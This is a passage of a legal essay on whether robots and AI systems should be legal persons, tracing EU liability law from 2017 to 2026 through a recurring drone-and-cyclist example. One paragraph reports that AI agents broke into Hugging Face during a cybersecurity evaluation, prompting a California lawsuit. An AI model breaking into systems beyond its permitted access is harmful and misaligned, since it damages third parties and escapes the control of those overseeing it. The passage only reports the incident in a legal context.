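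Van den Hoven van Genderen goes further than Pagallo and favours a limited legal personality for robots whose role in society requires it. Robohub's 2017 article *Artificial people* contains a similar argument. An industrial robot carries out instructions in a fixed process and does not need legal capacity, but a care robot has to make arrangements with physicians and suppliers. That is a good reason to let the care robot conclude agreements, but Teubner's partial capacity would be enough for that, with the care home or the patient as the contracting party. A supporter of personality would need an example in which the robot itself has to be the party.

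Claudio Novelli, an Italian legal scholar, bases the case for personality mainly on liability. He thinks giving AI systems personality could distribute the costs of unforeseeable harm efficiently, protect victims, and preserve incentives to produce and innovate. He also considers giving them contractual powers and some property rights. But protecting victims can conflict with preserving incentives. A manufacturer will be more willing to build drones if it can lose only €10,000 on each, but the cyclist then bears the other €30,000. If the law requires full cover, the cyclist is protected, but the manufacturer loses most of the advantage. Novelli therefore needs a reason to think that an electronic person would strike a better balance than strict liability with a cap and compulsory insurance, which a legislature can already combine.

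Hage (2016) started from a more philosophical question in *Should Autonomous Agents Be Liable for What They Do?* After comparing humans with autonomous agents, he concluded that it is sometimes desirable to hold either of them responsible and liable for what they did. Tjong Tjin Tai's 2017 analysis was about the people around the machine. It would not refute Hage, because a firm's ability to pay does not rule out holding the machine liable too.

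### The open letter and the experts' answer

In an open letter of April 2018, experts asked the Commission to reject electronic persons. They disputed the premise that liability for damage would be impossible to prove without them. They also thought that the Parliament had overestimated the abilities of even the most advanced robots and that science fiction had distorted its view of them. One signatory, a Utrecht academic, suggested in *Legal Status of Robots* on the RENFORCE Blog that people's views on the question may depend partly on whether they picture the warm-hearted robot of *Bicentennial Man* or the one in *Ex Machina*.

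The signatories were assessing what robots could do in 2018, and their assessment has little bearing on later machines. Their legal objections have held up better. They considered three models a legislature might use for the new status. Under the model of a natural person, a robot would acquire human rights, including dignity, pay and citizenship. Under the company model, it would need human beings to represent and direct it. Under the trust model, in which one person manages property for the benefit of another, it would need a human trustee.

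The objection about human rights fails, because a legislature can make a robot liable for debts without giving it a right to dignity. The objection about companies is stronger. Someone has to decide whether to settle or fight the cyclist's claim against the drone, and if the law appoints people to do that, the result looks very much like a company that owns a drone.

Tjong Tjin Tai's 2017 conclusion supports the signatories' claim that existing law can deal with liability. However, there is no evidence that he signed, and it is unclear what he thought of their other objections.

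In 2019 the Commission's expert group also concluded, on narrower grounds, that autonomous systems do not need legal personality for the purposes of liability. Even when a technology is fully autonomous, one can generally trace the harm to risks that existing persons should bear. Where one cannot, the experts preferred new laws directed at individuals over creating a new category of person. They added that an electronic person would need assets of its own, which would in effect cap its liability. Victims would try to get past the cap by suing the people behind the electronic person, and courts would face disputes about "piercing the electronic veil".

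Tjong Tjin Tai later supported strict liability for certain kinds of AI, which is close to what the group recommended for operators. It is unknown whether he shares the group's conclusion on personality. The group limited that conclusion to liability and took no position on company law, including whether an AI system could sit on a board, a question Hijink had raised in the Netherlands the same year.

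## European law and AI agents, 2019 to 2026

The European Parliament dropped the idea of electronic persons less than four years after suggesting it. Its resolution of 20 October 2020, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*, states that it is "not necessary to give legal personality to AI-systems". The Commission's expert group had reached the same conclusion a year earlier. The resolution passed by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. This vote is better evidence of members' views than the 2017 vote, because the whole of the 2020 text concerned liability for AI.

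### Operators instead of electronic persons

Members reasoned that harm involving an AI system nearly always results from someone building it, deploying it or interfering with it. They accepted that it may be impossible to trace the harm to a particular human decision, which in 2017 had been the main reason for considering a new legal status. But the law can hold people liable for creating, maintaining or controlling a risk without anyone having to identify that decision.

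The resolution therefore concentrated on operators, whom members compared to car owners. A frontend operator benefits from using the system and has some control over its risk. A backend operator continuously defines the system's features and supplies data and support. In the drone example, the parcel firm is the frontend operator, and a company that keeps sending the drone new maps and software could be the backend operator. The injured cyclist could recover the full €40,000 from either, and the two would divide the cost according to how much control each had.

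Members wanted strict liability and compulsory insurance for high-risk autonomous systems. The Commission would keep a list of these systems and review it at least every six months. If delivery drones were on the list, a parcel firm would have to pay for harm its drones caused, however carefully it had tested them.

The Commission instead proposed an AI liability directive in 2022 that would have kept fault liability but made fault cases easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases could have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. A cyclist hit by a drone would still have lost the case if the drone had been operated carefully.

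The Commission announced in its work programme for 2025 that it would withdraw even this modest proposal. Baeyaert (2025), in *Beyond Personhood*, blames a lack of agreement among member states and resistance from companies that feared litigation. Baeyaert also treats the withdrawal as a turn away from electronic personality, which is a stretch because the proposal had never included it.

### Software that keeps changing

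The reform that did become law, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), replaces the product liability directive of 1985 and makes software a product. In the Dutch government's *Nota naar aanleiding van het verslag* (2026), a reply to questions from members of parliament, ministers explain that software includes AI systems and that the law treats their providers as manufacturers. Software counts as a product whether it comes on a device, as a download or through the cloud, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Wist een software-update je foto's?* (2026). The directive can therefore cover a program on a distant server, whereas the robots that the European Parliament had in mind in 2017 needed a physical body.

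One of the Dutch parties asked why the bill did not define artificial intelligence. The government replied that the directive does not define it either, and that the broad concept of software is enough. A definition would be harder to avoid in a law on electronic persons, which would have to determine which robots are sophisticated enough to qualify.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large may expect. Dešić (2025), in *Legal Personhood for AI*, says the 1985 directive left open whether a learning system's autonomous behaviour can itself be a defect, and whether it is a development risk, for which the producer is not liable. The new directive requires courts to consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. According to its preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour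 causes harm. This largely answers the first question, but manufacturers can still raise the development-risk defence.

Manufacturers can still defend themselves by showing that the defect probably did not exist when they put the product on the market. They lose that defence if the defect comes from software or an update within their control, or from their failure to provide an update needed for safety. A manufacturer that can still send updates has this control. Its liability normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, even if the faulty update came later.

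Suppose the parcel firm buys a drone in 2027 and trains it on its own routes. Over the winter the drone learns to treat snow-covered cycle paths as landing sites. If the manufacturer still updates the flight software, it cannot rely only on the defence that the drone was safe when it left the factory. The manufacturer has a better argument if it no longer had access to the drone and the firm's training data caused the error. The cyclist could reply that a drone able to learn such a thing was unsafe from the start. The preamble supports the cyclist, but the courts have not yet decided such a case.

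### Proving the defect

The cyclist still has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link. But once the claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test records. The court presumes that the drone was defective if the manufacturer refuses, if the drone did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of accident, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

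The court also presumes that the defect caused the injury if the drone was defective and the injury is of a kind that such a defect typically causes. In technically complex cases, a claimant who would find it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link, even after disclosure, needs to show only that it is likely. The preamble gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions.

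A drone that comes down on a busy cycle path on a clear day has probably malfunctioned in an obvious way. The cyclist is then in much the same position as a victim under the French rule that Tjong Tjin Tai discussed in 2017, where liability depends on whether a thing was active and behaved abnormally. The main difference is that the keeper pays under the French rule, while under the directive the manufacturer pays and has more defences.

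The most important of these is the development-risk defence, which covers flaws that nobody could have discovered. Tjong Tjin Tai had singled it out under the old law. Member states may abolish it, but the Dutch government has chosen to keep it to preserve the existing balance between victims and businesses. The new directive narrows the defence, because the state of knowledge now also matters while the manufacturer keeps control of the product.

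### The Dutch bill

The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament. The old rules still apply to a drone that the parcel firm was already flying in 2025.

Member states also had until 9 December to adapt their own laws. The Dutch bill, number 36 906, amends Books 6 and 7 of the Civil Code, according to its explanatory memorandum from February, the Tweede Kamer's *Memorie van toelichting* (2026). The bill was still in the lower house on 3 September, when the government answered questions from four parties. On 30 November Welingelichte Kringen told consumers that the new rules would start on 9 December, but it is unclear whether both houses had passed the bill by then.

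A delay would matter because a victim cannot directly invoke a directive against a private company. Dutch courts would have to interpret the existing code in line with the directive as far as the code's wording allows. Sweden planned to be slightly late, and a parliamentary committee backed a law that would start on 1 January 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026).

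### Losses that remain uncovered

The directive introduces product liability for algorithms, one of the changes that Tjong Tjin Tai suggested in 2024. It does not make operators strictly liable, and it does very little about purely financial loss.

It compensates natural persons for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. Sveriges riksdag describes the cover for lost or corrupted data as compensation for purely financial loss, but this category is narrow. It excludes clients who lose their savings through an investment program, although under Dutch law they can still sue a careless firm. If the firm was careful, making the program a legal person would help these clients no more than it helped the cyclist, because any gain would again come from strict liability and the money available to pay claims.

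The man in Tjong Tjin Tai's 2016 report who lost his photographs through a helpdesk employee's mistake is a borderline case under the new rules. If a defective update had erased them, he could now claim compensation, including for the cost of recovering them. But the employee's mistake looks more like a badly performed service than a defective product, and the directive does not cover services in general. It covers a digital service only if a product cannot perform one of its functions without it. The Dutch government gives as examples live traffic data for a navigation system and a service that regulates the temperature of a smart refrigerator.

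The directive does not compensate companies, or self-employed people for damage to equipment they used only for work. If the drone had landed on a bakery's van, the bakery would have to claim under ordinary liability law. Adding the drone as another possible defendant would not remove this limit, because it restricts who can claim.

The directive also does not govern whether a contract is binding. Suppose the parcel firm's purchasing program orders 10,000 batteries when the firm needs 1,000. Dutch law generally protects a supplier who reasonably relied on the order, but it is less clear what reasonable reliance means when the supplier also uses a program and no human has read the order. If the purchasing program were a legal person, it could be the buyer, and the firm might not have to pay. The supplier would then probably ask the firm for a guarantee, and the law would still need a rule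 about mistaken orders.

Some Dutch politicians think the gaps are serious. On 9 November 2026, Dassen (2026) asked the government in *Motie van het lid Dassen over een juridisch kader voor de aansprakelijkheid* for a legal framework to clarify who is liable when AI models cause economic and social damage. Dassen based the motion on the view that criminal law is inadequate for AI, so it is weak evidence that private law has failed. Dassen also did not ask for AI models to be given legal personality.

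### Can an AI system be at fault?

In a March 2025 article, Dešić, a legal scholar at the University of Rijeka, argues that there is no liability gap because all harmful actions of an AI system can be attributed to its manufacturer or user. He would make manufacturers and providers of high-risk systems strictly liable and apply fault liability to users of other systems. He would not let anyone escape liability by blaming the system's autonomy.

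His claim that there is no gap is too strong. One can attribute an accident to a careful firm and still be unable to make the firm pay under fault liability. Dešić needs strict liability for such cases, but his proposal leaves them unresolved for systems that are not high-risk.

Tjong Tjin Tai is more convincing on what would follow if an AI system became a person. A legislature would have to decide whether the system is liable for fault, strictly liable, or covered by a no-fault scheme. Fault is hard to apply. Dešić thinks that present systems have no will and cannot intend anything, and that the reasonable-person standard does not suit machines as different as translation programs and aircraft. Strict liability avoids that difficulty, but it can apply just as well to the manufacturer or user.

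The debtor also has to be identifiable. Dešić notes that programs move between computers and are constantly updated, so it can be hard to tell whether a program is still the same one. A drone has a body that can carry a registration number, but an online agent may run as hundreds of copies. If one copy causes damage, the law would have to specify whether that copy owes the money or all of them do. This question does not have to be settled for a claim against the company that runs them.

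A recent American lawsuit takes that simpler route. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. California is suing the developer for its own conduct, much as a Dutch claimant could sue a firm for taking too little care. The case is undecided and falls under American law, so it does not confirm Tjong Tjin Tai's view of European liability law.

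### Recognition without liability, and rights from compassion

Baeyaert wants to separate personality from liability altogether. He proposes a limited legal recognition of AI that would depend on the context and leave ultimate liability with human beings. This avoids the danger that developers will shift the blame to an AI system with no money. It is harder to say what the recognition is for. Baeyaert hopes that it will fill gaps in oversight and enforcement, but a regulator can require companies to register their systems, keep records and submit to audits without giving the systems any legal status, just as cars are registered and inspected without being legal persons.

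In *Ons vermogen tot medelijden brengt ons steeds dichterbij rechten voor robots* (2025), Alex de Wit, a lawyer with the Dutch police, and Jan-Peter Soenveld, a researcher at Saxion University of Applied Sciences, argue that human compassion is what matters for robot rights, not whether robots can think or suffer. People who watched a video of a humanoid robot being dragged along by a chain around its neck were upset, and de Wit and Soenveld expect such reactions to become stronger as robots look and behave more like people. They think the public will eventually want the law to protect robots.

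They add an argument from Kant, who thought that people who are cruel to animals may become cruel to each other. They also mention an Argentine court that freed a chimpanzee, Cecilia, from solitary confinement because of her "animal essence". Robots might have a "robotic essence", and a graduated system could give them some protection, perhaps including a right not to be destroyed without good reason.

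Compassion may well explain why people will want such laws, but it is a weaker reason for giving the rights to the robot. Kant's argument supports a duty on people not to be cruel, and the law can impose that duty without making the robot a person, just as many countries ban cruelty to animals without making them persons. The comparison with Cecilia the chimpanzee is also doubtful, since she had an interest in leaving the cage whether or not anyone felt sorry for her.

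De Wit and Soenveld ask who is liable when an autonomous car hits someone, but they do not answer, and their argument for rights does not help them do so. Rights based on compassion would favour humanoid robots with faces, although a parcel drone or a trading program can do more damage and arouses no sympathy. A status that gives robots rights could even conflict with one that makes them liable. If a robot owed a cyclist €40,000 and owned only its hardware, a right not to be destroyed could stop the cyclist from having it sold for parts.
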